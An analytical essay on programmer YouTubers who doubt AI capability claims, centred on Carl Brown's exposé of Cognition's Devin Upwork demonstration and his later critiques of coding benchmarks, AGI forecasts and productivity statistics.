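# Programmers on YouTube who doubt AI capability claims, and what their doubt implies about AI risk

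## The channels and the claims they dispute

Programming channels on YouTube teach languages and tools, comment on industry news and give career advice, and since 2024 several popular ones have devoted much of their time to artificial intelligence. Some of their hosts tell viewers that AI companies exaggerate. They dispute capability claims, which are statements by a company, a researcher or the press about what an AI system can do. Capability skepticism is the view that such claims are inflated. It may concern the systems on sale now, future systems or both, and people who argue about it often fail to say which they mean. In *AI resistance considered harmful (for programmers)*, Vivek Haldar calls the hosts of this genre "AI dunkers" and argues that they harm the beginners who listen to them. The label describes the video thumbnails more accurately than the hosts, at least in the two best-known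 cases.

### The hosts

Carl Brown runs the channel Internet of Bugs. He has more than 37 years of experience as a developer at Amazon, IBM, Sun Microsystems and various startups, according to Quincy Larson, who interviewed him in early 2026 for freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming for free. On his Substack page, Brown says his recent work has largely been explaining the reality of AI "to people inundated by Hype".

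Internet of Bugs had 86,100 subscribers and 53 videos in early November 2025. Much of its reputation comes from Brown's 25-minute dissection of a demonstration of Devin, which the startup Cognition announced in 2024 as the first AI software engineer. That video had about 540,000 views by then, more than twice as many as any other on the channel. Brown's other videos are less one-sided. Some cover job interviews, a worldwide computer outage and books on code style. In 2024 he titled one video "No, Devin is not a Software Engineer. but it *is* really cool." and another, on OpenAI's model o1, "ChatGPT-O1 Changes Programming as a Profession. I really hated saying that." He has also argued on the channel that AI will not wipe out humanity.

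In February 2025 he added a free newsletter. Brown (2025) explained in the first issue that he needed somewhere to put facts that surfaced after a video went out, research he had cut from a script, and answers to viewers' questions about the news, but did not want a "news of the week reaction" channel. He sent eight issues between February and April, and he explains his reasoning more fully in them than in his video titles.

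ThePrimeagen is Michael Paulson, who streams himself programming and posts videos on YouTube. He spent ten years at Netflix, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for ThePrimeagen* he describes himself as a tools engineer because he spent most of that decade building tools for other developers. He has therefore thought for a long time about what makes programmers productive, and he is most vocal in doubting AI on that question. When freeCodeCamp interviewed him in 2024, he had recently left Netflix to stream full-time, a dozen hours a week to more than 1,000 viewers. He had also removed GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as the programmer types, from his editor. He still expected AI to create more developer jobs than it destroyed.

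Theo Browne, known online as Theo or t3.gg, argues with both AI's promoters and its doubters. He used to be an engineer at the streaming site Twitch and founded T3 Chat, an AI chat application. According to his conference profile, AI Engineer's *Theo Browne*, he believes AI is fundamentally changing what small software teams can accomplish. Yet he objected when Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted vibe coding (accepting an AI's code without reading it) and warned that developers who held back would be left behind. According to a machine-written summary, TwinMind's *My Thoughts On "Vibe Coding" (And Prime)*, he replied that he did well with React, a popular tool for building websites, after taking it up five or six years after its release, and that latecomers often avoid learning the wrong patterns. In May 2026 he responded to ThePrimeagen. According to another machine-written summary,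 YouTube Summaries' *Prime is right about AI* (2026), he conceded that careless AI code burdens its reviewers and that juniors who let the AI do everything stop building intuition. He would not concede that the tools do serious engineering more harm than good.

All three have money at stake. T3 Chat earns seven figures a year, according to Indie Hackers' *Theo Browne on how he's bringing in over $1M/yr*. ThePrimeagen makes courses for Boot.dev, a site that teaches programming, and on one of his channels he sent viewers there during a video about a programmer who had given up AI editors (ThePrimeTime, 2025, *Prime Reacts*). In his April 2025 newsletter, Brown was looking for developers who wanted help starting their own software businesses. These interests don't refute anyone's claims, but they do mean that viewers cannot treat any of the three as disinterested.

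### Models, agents, benchmarks and demonstrations

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers have it predict each next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous quantity of writing, and they slightly adjust billions of internal numbers whenever a prediction is poor. The trained model can continue almost any passage plausibly, and it writes at length by adding each prediction to the passage and predicting again. It can also write programs, because much of the training text is computer code. Companies then train the model further on human ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Brown maintained in his newsletter that AI is good at repeating what it has memorized, but bad at judgement and at anything with few examples in its training data. One point in dispute is how far the further training takes a model beyond memorization.

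A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human direction. Suppose a shop's website charges the wrong tax. Someone types a description of the fault, and the software around the language model sends the model that description and a list of permitted actions, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test. The model's output names one of these actions. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and this repeats until the tests pass or the agent stops. On the programming show The Stand, a developer named Adam, who worked on the agent OpenCode, contrasted this with the older habit of asking a chatbot questions in a browser and pasting in its code. He also admitted that for several months in 2025 he built OpenCode mostly by hand, and would forget to use it for a week or more at a time.

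A benchmark compares AI systems by giving them the same set of tasks and scoring them by the same rule. One common kind uses puzzles from programming contests. The model writes a program for each puzzle, a computer runs the program on prepared inputs, and the score is the share of puzzles the model gets right. The score covers only tasks of that kind, and the model's training data may have included some of the answers.

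In a product demonstration, the company chooses the task, records its system at work and publishes the recording. Viewers cannot tell whether it took ten attempts to get a good one. Even an honest demonstration shows only that the system did the task once, whereas a benchmark score at least counts the failures.

### What a programmer can check

Most people who watch an AI agent write code see text scroll past, then a message that the task succeeded. A programmer can pause the recording, read the code, run it, and compare the result with what the customer asked for. Working programmers also know how much of the job is deciding what to build, keeping old code working and taking responsibility for the result, so they can tell whether a task is really like paid work or only looks like it.

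They are also good at noticing vague statistics. In March 2025 Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, said that AI had written 95% of the code for about a quarter of its current startups. Brown took this to mean that the founders used an editor in which a language model completed their lines, which he thought far less impressive than the press coverage implied. He also wrote that the speed at which people write code doesn't measure its quality. Slightly more than half of Y Combinator's companies are still alive after ten years, so he suggested watching whether this batch does better or worse, and guessed it would do worse. That is a sensible test, and he proposed it because he thinks about software as a business. He acknowledged that his reading of the 95% was a guess, and it may have understated AI's role. Y Combinator cited the same survey while promoting vibe coding, so some of the founders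 probably meant more than autocompletion.

Checking a claim about an AI system requires the system's output and the knowledge to judge it. Forecasting requires a view on how much computing power companies will buy, how much each increase will improve the models, whether researchers will find better training methods, and whether success on clean tasks carries over to messy ones. Building software teaches programmers little about most of these. Robert Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, called the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work. He counted simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork among the best attempts to measure that gap. Programmers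 can contribute here because they know a great deal about messy work, but they have no special knowledge of how fast the gap will close.

Brown's own record illustrates the difficulty. In 2024 he claimed in a video title that a coding AI like Devin could "NEVER" replace mid-level and senior software engineers. His reluctant video about o1 followed later that year. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can change a profession without replacing the people in it, but a viewer of the first video would not have expected the second position so soon.

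Programmers with similar expertise also disagree about what the same AI tools can do now. In June 2025 Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, recommended an essay by Thomas Ptacek, who wrote that his skeptical friends were smarter than he was but that their arguments were "unserious".

### Five meanings of "overhyped"

People who say that AI is overhyped may mean that a company misdescribed a particular demonstration. The standard example is Brown's case against Devin. Cognition's video presented the agent as completing a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, but Brown found that Devin was "debugging" code it had written itself. Whether a complaint like this is true depends on what the recording shows, so it would remain true even if Devin later became much better.

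Others argue that benchmarks do not measure real work. In February 2025 Brown discussed a video in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company's first reasoning model had ranked about millionth in the world at competitive programming, that its o3 model had ranked 175th, and that an internal model ranked around 50th. Brown's objection, which is compatible with those numbers, was that nobody had shown the ranking to correlate with business value, and that solving coding puzzles does not make someone a good developer.

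A third meaning is that present systems are unreliable. Josh Comeau, in *The Post-Developer Era*, cites a team that gave Devin 20 tasks and saw it complete 3. The testers worked for an AI startup and were enthusiastic about the product at first, so hostility does not explain the result. But they published it in January 2025, and it covers only one product as it was then. The systems also invent facts. The programmer aphyr (2026), in *The Future of Everything Is Lies*, describes a speaker who credited him with a quotation and an article that a language model had invented. He runs into such falsehoods nearly every day.

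The claim that AI does not help skilled people goes further than the claim that it is unreliable, because an unreliable assistant can still save time. Johno Whitaker, one of the Devin testers, made the stronger claim about that product, saying that the tasks it could manage were so small and well defined that he might as well do them himself. ThePrimeagen makes a related objection. According to the machine summary YouTube Summaries' *PewDiePie embraces failure, Linux, and coding* (2026), he argues that developers who rely on agents lose the ability to struggle with a problem, read error messages and learn. A tool could have that effect over several years even if it saved an expert an afternoon. By contrast, Willison (2026), in *Lenny's Podcast*, said in November that his engineering skills are the reason he can work so fast with agents, and that typing out the code is the only one of an engineer's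 responsibilities that is fading away.

Finally, some people mean that the current method, training language models with more and more data and computing power, cannot reach AGI. Brown (2025) gave his March 17, 2025 issue a subject line about the week's arguments for and against AGI and invited readers to guess which side he thought was correct. His remarks about memorizing leave little doubt that he favored the arguments against. But going from "bad at judgement" to "will never have judgement" requires assuming that the weakness comes from the method and that no further training will remove it. There may be good reasons to believe that, but a list of today's failures is not enough to establish it.

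A person can hold any one of these views and reject the other four. Browne agrees that careless AI code is a real burden but denies that agents are useless to experienced engineers. Brown thought Devin was "really cool" but criticized its advertising in detail. A researcher who expects AGI within a few years can accept everything Brown said about the Upwork video. A programmer who uses agents all day may still think the method will stall well short of AGI.

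The complaints about demonstrations, benchmarks, reliability and usefulness concern systems that exist. Anyone with access and patience can test these complaints, and the answer can change with the next release unless the complaint is about a particular recording. In February 2025 Brown wrote that he had yet to hear of a language model that debugged real code very well. A year later, freeCodeCamp published an interview with him and linked to a report from the AI company Anthropic on how good its model Claude 4.6 was at finding bugs, which is a large part of debugging but not all of it. The claim about AGI is the only forecast among the five, and nobody can settle it by inspecting the code that agents write today.

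## The Devin demonstration and what the video proved

Cognition announced Devin on March 12, 2024, when the company was a few months old. Its founding team held ten gold medals from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and the company had raised $21 million from Founders Fund and other investors. Chief executive Scott Wu (2024) called Devin a "tireless, skilled teammate" in the announcement, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, and wrote that it could carry out engineering work involving thousands of decisions. The announcement included short videos. In one, Devin built and published a website that runs the Game of Life, a simple simulation of growing and dying cells. In another, it set up further training for a language model, starting from a link to a researcher's code.

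According to The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI powered software developer Devin for better programming*, Cognition let only selected developers from a waiting list try Devin and disclosed little about how it worked or which AI models it used. Two of Wu's claims were still specific enough to check. He wrote that Devin had solved 13.86% of the problems in a benchmark made from real software faults, and that it could do real jobs on Upwork.

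### The benchmark score

The benchmark, SWE-bench, contains 2,294 issues from popular open-source Python projects. An issue is a bug report or feature request posted on GitHub, where most such projects keep their code. The project's developers had already resolved each issue and added a test that failed before their fix and passed after it. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it has to change the code so that all the tests pass.

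Three days after the launch, Cognition explained its method in its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). The company reported that Devin solved 79 of 570 issues, a random quarter of the benchmark, with no human help and a limit of 45 minutes per issue. The engineers sensibly deleted the later history of each project so that Devin could not look up the real fix, restored the tests in case Devin had edited them, and read through the successful runs to make sure that it had not found the answer online. They acknowledged that the models inside Devin had trained on code from these projects, and said the same was true of the rival models.

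The best earlier results were 1.96% for a model that used a search program to find the right files and 4.80% for a model given a list of the files to edit. Cognition admitted that neither was strictly comparable with Devin, which could open any file, run tests and try again. Trying again seems to have helped, since 72% of Devin's successes took more than ten minutes. So part of the gap was due to the advantage any agent has over a model that answers once. The Decoder called the score "not outstanding", though well ahead of the other models on the benchmark, and noted that the comparison left out newer models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo.

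Cognition also published some of Devin's failures. One task required adding the same option to every dataset in a machine learning library. Devin added it to several but missed two, and failed the tests. In another task, from a program for symbolic mathematics, it edited the wrong part of the code. A few tasks were unfair. One could be passed only with an exact error message that nobody could have guessed from the issue. When the engineers gave Devin the tests in advance, it passed 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

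Cognition seems to have reported the figure honestly, and it means that Devin, working alone, failed to resolve about six in seven issues. That was a real advance on earlier systems, but the title "AI software engineer" was already hard to reconcile with Cognition's own number.

### The Upwork job

Wu wrote more casually about Upwork, saying that Cognition had tried giving Devin real jobs there "and it could do those too!" The YouTube video's description went further and invited viewers to watch Devin get paid for doing work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* quotes a company statement that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork". The technology news site The Information reported that people on X and Reddit declared software engineering dead as a career.

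Brown published his reply, "Debunking Devin: 'First AI Software Engineer' Upwork lie exposed!", in April 2024. He compared the recording with the client's posting and the code the posting referred to.

The client wanted to run some image-analysis models from a GitHub repository, an online folder that holds a project's code. He asked for an estimate and detailed instructions for running them on EC2, Amazon's service for renting servers. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reports that Cognition gave Devin only the posting's first sentence, about running the models, and told it to "figure it out", so Devin never received the request for instructions. This omission counts against Cognition's staff more than against Devin, because they chose what to give it.

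By Wu's own description, Devin delivered code to run a computer vision model and a report on a sample of the results. The client had asked for neither. Brown found nothing in the recording to support the claim about payment, and it is hard to see what the client would have paid for. Most of the case against the advertisement rests on these two points, which are also the easiest to confirm because anyone can read the posting and compare it with what Devin produced.

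Brown then showed that the job needed almost no programming. The repository's README, a file of instructions for users, explained how to run the models with existing scripts. Brown followed it and had to change only one line, although the project was old. Devin did not appear to use the README. It drew up a long plan, ticked off the items and wrote new code, which Brown thought made the job look harder than it was. "All of this stuff makes it look like Devin did a bunch of work," he said in the video, which Tangermann quotes in *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*.

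Brown's decades of experience made the job look simpler than it was for the client, a YouTuber named Felipe who goes by Computer Vision Engineer. According to 80 Level, Felipe had not managed to get the right versions of the software to work together. A good answer would have saved him trouble. He later made his own video about what Devin got wrong.

The most impressive part of the recording was the debugging, in which Devin found and fixed errors that seemed to be in the client's code. Brown looked for the files containing those errors in the client's repository, and they were not there. Some of the errors were also of a kind that a human programmer would never make. He concluded that Devin had written the files itself and was fixing its own mistakes. This is an inference, because the video never shows where the files came from, but it is hard to think of another explanation.

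Everyone who writes code makes mistakes and fixes them, and an agent that can fix its own is better than one that can't. Finding a fault in a stranger's code is a separate and more valuable skill, because the programmer first has to work out what the stranger meant the code to do. Cognition's benchmark gave some evidence that Devin could do this about one time in seven, but the Upwork video gave none.

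Brown also criticized the quality of the code. Devin wrote its own low-level loop to read a file, although Python's standard library has functions for this. It also ran a command that took the first five lines of a file and then the last five lines of those five. Neither did any damage, but the loop is extra code to maintain, and the command suggests that the model was imitating a common pattern without keeping track of what it did.

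The edited recording made the work look quick, but the timestamps in the chat spanned many hours and continued into the next day. The Information put the total at more than six hours. Brown did what the client had asked for in about 30 minutes. The comparison may be unfair to Devin, because the timestamps include any time it spent waiting for a person to reply. A slow agent can also be worth having if it costs little and needs no supervision, so the timestamps are better evidence about the editing of the video than about the value of the product.

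80 Level also reported that Devansh, a machine learning engineer, had noticed the words "road damage" in the search box of the Upwork page. Someone at Cognition had apparently searched for that type of job. 80 Level fairly added that companies often handpick examples for their advertising.

As Tangermann reports, Brown called Devin's work "honestly, as far as I'm concerned, kind of impressive", but contrasted it with what an Upwork job should involve and with the company's promise about watching Devin get paid, which he called "just a lie". Brown uses AI tools for his own coding. He said that exaggeration was normal in the industry, but that he spoke up in this case because the video's description was false, many people had repeated it without checking, and non-programmers had come to believe that AI might soon replace programmers. He asked companies to tell the truth about their products,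 and journalists and influencers to have someone check a claim before they spread it.

Cognition does not seem to have answered Brown. Its list of blog posts shows nothing between the technical report of March 15, 2024, and a product update on June 5, and no reply elsewhere has come to light, though someone at the company may have responded on social media. The video did not put off investors either. Founders Fund led a round at a $2 billion valuation in April, the month the video appeared. At the end of March, Mollman (2024), in *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation*, had offered the company's fundraising as a sign that AI might be in a bubble.

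### A month with the product

Brown had only a recording to work from. Customers could learn more by using Devin themselves once Cognition opened it to everyone on December 10, 2024, at $500 a month for engineering teams. Answer.AI, an independent research lab whose staff regularly try out AI tools for programmers, spent a month with it. In January 2025, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reported the result that Comeau cites, 3 successes in 20 tasks. Devin failed at 14 of the others, and the outcome of the remaining 3 was unclear. The team's list of tasks shows which ones failed.

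| Kind of task | Success | Unclear | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyzing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modifying an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin's three successes came early. In the first task, it moved data from Notion, a note-taking application, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the technical documentation for both services and told the user which menus to click to set up access. The task took about an hour, including a few minutes of the user's time. In the second, Whitaker, working entirely from his phone, had Devin build a program to check claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. In the third, Devin researched how to build a chat bot. Its sample code was not entirely correct, but the person who asked wanted only the general idea.

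After that the results got worse. One tester asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that does not allow this. Devin worked on it for more than a day and invented features that Railway does not have. When asked to collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar, it got stuck trying to read the structure of the web pages. Its security review of a repository with fewer than 700 lines of code reported some real weaknesses and many that did not exist. Another tester wanted a check for conflicts between a user's input and a database. He spent several hours on Devin's attempts, gave up, and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes.

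The team worried more about Devin's unpredictability than its failure rate. They could not tell in advance which tasks would work, and tasks that resembled the early successes failed in new ways. A tool that fails only at known jobs is easy to use because people can avoid giving it those jobs, but Devin's users had to check everything and often discovered failures late.

With only 20 tasks, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The testers also did not choose the tasks at random. One was impossible, and several depended on nbdev, a tool that is important at Answer.AI but that many programmers have never used. However, Husain said that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, had not had the same trouble with the lab's own tools. The team generally preferred such assistants because the programmer stays in charge and can correct a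 mistake after a minute instead of a day.

Answer.AI's result also fits Cognition's own benchmark better than the headlines suggested. Customers had heard Devin described as a software engineer, but it had solved only 14% of the problems when Cognition tested it on SWE-bench. In Answer.AI's test, it succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved existing work. If its true success rate on such tasks had been 14%, it would still have succeeded at none of them about a quarter of the time. The tasks were different, so the match proves little, but Answer.AI's result can be explained without assuming that the benchmark score was false.

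In his newsletter of February 10, 2025, Brown linked to the Answer.AI report and a similar account by a Stanford researcher who builds and evaluates agents, and observed that few people seemed impressed. He also wrote that he was surprised by how poorly Devin was doing, just as he had been surprised in 2024 to find it "debugging" its own code, because he had thought it reasonable to expect a language model to be able to debug. This is evidence against the suspicion that he set out to find fault. He had expected more of the technology than it delivered, and his skepticism at that point came from examining it.

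A month later, the startup behind an agent called Manus also claimed to have solved problems on Upwork. OpenAI researchers had just built a benchmark from more than 1,400 real Upwork tasks. Brown noted that the Manus team had been smart enough not to say that anyone paid the agent, and had posted no video of the work for someone to pick apart. The best example he could find was a video in which Manus wrote a script to turn a data file into a spreadsheet, a $10 job, and nobody in it checked whether the answers were right. Exposing one false demonstration may have led other companies to make vaguer claims, which are harder to debunk.

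### How far the evidence goes

The case against the advertisement is very strong. Cognition said Devin had completed a paid job, but the company's own recording showed it doing something the client had not asked for. The case that Devin was a weak product rests on a benchmark Cognition ran itself and a month of use by people who were hopeful at first. That second case holds for 2024 and the first weeks of 2025.

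None of this is evidence about the speed of improvement, which can only be measured by running the same test on the product at two different dates. Brown examined a single recording from early 2024, and the Answer.AI team tested Devin during a single month. Devin's scores of 13.86% in March and 15% the following winter don't show whether it improved over those nine months, because the first comes from fixing issues in famous Python projects and the second from odd jobs around a research lab. In its technical report, Cognition predicted that agents would "dramatically improve in the near future". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Brown's video is not evidence for or against the prediction, because it covers only what Devin had already done.

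People drew forecasts from the exposé anyway. 80 Level ended its article on the affair by suggesting that human software engineers wouldn't be out of work any time soon, and Brown claimed in 2024 that such an AI could never replace experienced engineers. An exposé of one advertisement supports neither forecast. The people who declared their profession dead after watching the original demonstration had also based a forecast on too little evidence.

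There was already a hint that Devin's abilities could change quickly for reasons outside Cognition's control. Devin is built around language models that Cognition can replace. In a customer story about Cognition, Anthropic reports that merged pull requests per week rose to 3.5 times their former level after Cognition adopted its model Claude Sonnet 3.6. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and it is merged when someone accepts it. Anthropic was selling the model, and the count would also grow if more people used Devin. Still, a jump of that size after a change of model shows why a test of an agent goes out of date so fast.

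### Devin in 2026

On December 3, 2026, Cognition announced that it had raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion. Its revenue run-rate, meaning current sales projected over a full year, was more than $1.4 billion (Cognition, 2026). In September, when its revenue was close to $900 million, it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $48 billion, according to *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026). The December round was its third of the year and brought its valuation to three times what it was in May, according to *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

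Like the 2024 valuation, this one is poor evidence about the product because it reflects what investors hope for. Husain and colleagues had written in their conclusion that company valuations have "minimal relationship to real-world utility". Revenue is better evidence, because customers can stop paying for something that wastes their engineers' time, but not all of Cognition's revenue comes from the agent that Answer.AI tested. In July 2025 Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf, a code editor with AI features, which it now sells as Devin Desktop.

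The list of customers includes Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz, NASA and the US Navy. Cognition, citing the transcript of Citi's third-quarter earnings call, reports that Citi has given Devin to 14,000 engineers and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30%. A bank has reasons to tell shareholders that its AI spending is paying off. Even so, a deployment on that scale is very different from January 2025, when a small team of enthusiasts could find no use for Devin after a month.

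Cognition also says that the number of Devin pull requests merged each day has risen 95% since September. This is closer to a measure of useful work than anything in the 2024 launch, because someone accepted each change. But Cognition doesn't give the starting number, and a merged change could be anything from a one-line correction to a new feature. The count also leaves out attempts that customers threw away. When Answer.AI counted such attempts, they made up most of its results. Readers who remember the Upwork video have good reason to want the failure rate too.

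In 2024 Devin took one task at a time. According to Cognition's 2026 posts, it can now split a large task among a team of other Devins, each on its own virtual computer, and the company's engineers use Devin to build Devin. Cognition has also begun to train its own models for software work, and in March it published an early preview of one, SWE-1.6, on its blog. Its newest product, Devin Bots, continuously maintains one area of a customer's software. The December announcement describes bots that turn bug reports into finished fixes and keep a company's Android app matched to its iPhone version. About a fifth of all Devin sessions now involve security work. The Answer.AI team had earlier seen Devin report nonexistent weaknesses in that kind of task.

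These are again a company's descriptions of its own product, so the lesson of the Upwork video applies to them. One result from 2026 is easier for outsiders to verify. In September, the Cognition engineer Eric Lu announced that he had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a public list cryptographers made to test how hard a common type of encryption is to break. Factoring it means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it, so anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. It was the largest number on the list that anyone had publicly factored, and in November Lu announced the factors of a larger one, RSA-270. He used a program for graphics processors that he had developed and operated with Devin. An expert chose the problem and directed the work, whereas at the 2024 launch Cognition had promised an engineer that could complete tasks on its own.

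## Why Internet of Bugs distrusts benchmarks and forecasts

Brown's Devin video dealt with a single recording, but in the newsletters he sent in early 2025 he argued more broadly that test scores are poor evidence of what AI can do at work, and that AGI is probably decades away. His arguments about measurement are mostly good, partly because he knows the work people are trying to measure. He based his doubts about AGI on other people's research and journalism, which he checked much less closely than Cognition's video.

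### Memorization

Brown thinks language models do well when nearly every copy of the answer on the internet is correct. His example is LeetCode, a site of practice puzzles for job interviews, whose solutions people have posted in many tutorials. When much of the code online contains mistakes, he wrote, whether the model gets it right seems to be a coin flip. He concludes from this that models mostly repeat what they have memorized.

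As evidence, Brown cited *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), which tested models on completing bug-prone code. Of the bugs the models produced, 44% were identical to faulty code that developers had later corrected. The most likely explanation is that the models copied from their training data. This supports the claim that memory influences their output, but not the stronger claim that the output comes almost entirely from memory. The pattern Brown described would also appear if models could reason a little, because problems with thousands of correct solutions online tend to be common and easy. Separating the two explanations requires testing models on problems that are not online.

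So Brown had good reason to welcome ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark published on March 24, 2025. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models on their own scored 0%, and systems that reason at length before answering scored in the single digits, although at least two people had solved each task within two attempts. Brown called it a great benchmark for telling "understanding" from "regurgitating". He compared it to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a shape-based intelligence test from the 1930s, and suggested that test makers had since moved to using more text because it is cheaper to produce, which would leave few picture puzzles with answers on the web. He admitted he had no statistics to support this.

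The low scores showed that models were bad at these puzzles, though part of the trouble may have been that models usually receive the grids as text. Supporters of AI could also point to the first version of the test, which rested on the same idea. In December 2024, just as programs were getting close to solving it, its creators acknowledged that it might be flawed. Later that month OpenAI's o3 scored above 75% on it. Either o3 had shown some reasoning or the puzzles did not measure reasoning, in which case low scores on the second version might also mean less than Brown thought. But Brown had endorsed a test that AI systems could in principle pass, so later scores on it are evidence for or against his view.

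### Contest puzzles

Besides noting the missing link to business value, Brown claimed in his reply to Sam Altman about competitive programming that OpenAI had trained its models on the contest material in advance. He mockingly translated Altman's remarks as a prediction that by the end of the year the model might look up answers in its storage faster than a human could write the program. But he added that the video as a whole was less bad than its title.

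The premise about correlation is sound, but if nobody has shown a link between contest rank and useful work, that only makes rank weak evidence of useful work. A link may still exist. Among people there probably is one, since employers have used such puzzles in interviews for years. It may not carry over to models, because a person who wins contests has usually learned a lot else about software, and a model trained on puzzles may not have.

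The premise about memory is weaker. OpenAI's earlier models had also learned from the internet, and the first reasoning model ranked about millionth. If looking up answers were enough, that model should have done well too. Something else had improved, most likely through further training on problems with checkable solutions. In April Brown quoted a researcher who said that generating many answers and searching for the best one fails when "we can't write code to define what we want". That limit is a better argument against Altman than memorization, because contest problems come with an automatic checker and most paid work doesn't. It implies that AI may improve quickly at tasks people can check by machine and more slowly at others.

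Academics have made the same case more carefully. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public lecture at Princeton, Melanie Mitchell discussed models that had passed the bar exam and the medical licensing exam. She pointed out that a human who passes can do many other things that a model may not be able to do. Arvind Narayanan extended the point to forecasts. He said that researchers define a benchmark that captures a tiny part of a job, watch the scores climb, and project that AI will take over the job in three years. His example was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted in 2016 that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Narayanan said that people in a profession often understand AI's limits there better than AI researchers do.

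That would favor Brown on software. However, the same conversation showed how quickly a list of failures goes out of date. One of their examples was a chatbot that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one. Narayanan told the audience that new products from Google and OpenAI, released within about a week of the lecture, seemed to have fixed this, and Mitchell replied that she had to update her talk every three days.

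Brown's complaint about benchmarks was close to the majority view among specialists. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Three quarters of respondents agreed that a lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems was holding back research, and 8% disagreed.

### The missing client

Brown called OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, which met some of his objections, better than any other benchmark he had seen. It consists of more than 1,400 Upwork jobs, worth $1 million in all, that one company, Expensify, had paid freelancers to do. OpenAI hired professional programmers to write tests that decide whether the model's code works, so the benchmark could include jobs that had come without tests. A model's score is the total price of the jobs it completes, and Brown thought price was a reasonable measure of difficulty.

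He had several smaller complaints. All the code seemed to be for one kind of web software, which makes it unrepresentative of the profession. He found no sign that the tests checked whether a model had broken something else while making its change. He also expected future models to memorize the answers, since Expensify's code is public.

Brown's main objection to the SWE-Lancer benchmark was that it leaves out the client. A freelancer has to find a job, bid for it, write a proposal, and ask questions until they know what the customer wants. Brown wrote that SWE-Lancer put whatever the original programmer had learned from those questions into the prompt, so the model only had to reproduce the code. Some publications nevertheless claimed in headlines that AI could earn $400,000 on Upwork.

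The argument against those headlines is valid, and its premises look true. No model had earned anything. The Devin affair illustrates why the client matters, since Devin never received most of the client's request. A model that performs well with complete instructions may do badly when nobody has worked them out.

SWE-Lancer overstated what a model could do alone, but a freelancer could still have gained a lot by talking to the client and handing the coding to a model. If the $400,000 in the headlines was accurate, the best model could already do the coding part of jobs worth two fifths of the total, and a freelancer might have paid well for that. The write-up that Brown recommended also described SWE-Lancer as a test of management as well as coding, so the researchers had not ignored judgement completely.

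### Efficiency and technical debt

In March 2025 Lori Beer, the global chief information officer of JPMorgan Chase, said that the bank's coding assistant had made tens of thousands of its engineers 10% to 20% more productive. Brown asked what that meant. After 35 years in the business, he wrote, he still had no answer to the question of how to measure a programmer's efficiency. He proposed a formula of his own:

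efficiency = (tasks accomplished − technical debt incurred) / time elapsed

Technical debt is the future work that hasty or badly organized code creates. A programmer who copies the same calculation into five places finishes today's task quickly, but whoever changes the calculation next year must find and edit all five copies.

Suppose a programmer finishes 10 tasks in a month and leaves behind technical debt that will take as much work as 1 task to fix. Her net output is 9 tasks. With an AI assistant she finishes 12, a 20% gain, which is the top of JPMorgan's range. If her debt rises to 3 tasks, her net output is still 9. If it rises in proportion, to 1.2, her net output rises 20%, to 10.8. Counting only finished tasks would show a 20% gain in both cases.

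According to Brown, time is easy to measure and tasks are fairly easy, but technical debt is very hard. A company could in principle trace every bug back to the code that caused it and add up the cost of the repairs. He had never seen anyone do this thoroughly, and JPMorgan could not have done it yet, because many of the bugs would not have surfaced. His conclusion that the bank had not established a net gain follows from these premises.

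He then predicted that companies relying heavily on AI-written code would have a lot of debt to clean up. The formula can't support that, since unmeasured debt may be large or small. His evidence was a GitClear report of a fourfold growth in duplicated code, and the explanation he drew from it is plausible. An assistant asked for a function often writes a new one without checking whether the project already has it, and the slightly different copies then develop their own bugs. But GitClear sells software for analyzing code. In the March newsletter he had mocked another company for defining technical debt as whatever its own product measures, and a reader could fairly suspect GitClear of the same thing.

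In 2025, defenders of AI tools could have replied that human programmers also create technical debt, and that an assistant can help remove it. A newer reply is that debt matters less when code is quick to produce. In June 2026 Willison quoted the engineer Charity Majors, who wrote that in 2025 lines of code went from something people reused and cared for to something "disposable and regenerable". If a team can replace a bad component in an afternoon, the debt in it is small. But Majors was arguing for more engineering discipline, and two months later Willison quoted Florian Herrengt's description of a team on its fourth attempt to fix the same bug. The person who worked on the feature doesn't know where its data comes from and has to ask the AI. That team's debt is its lack of understanding, which regenerating the code would not fix.

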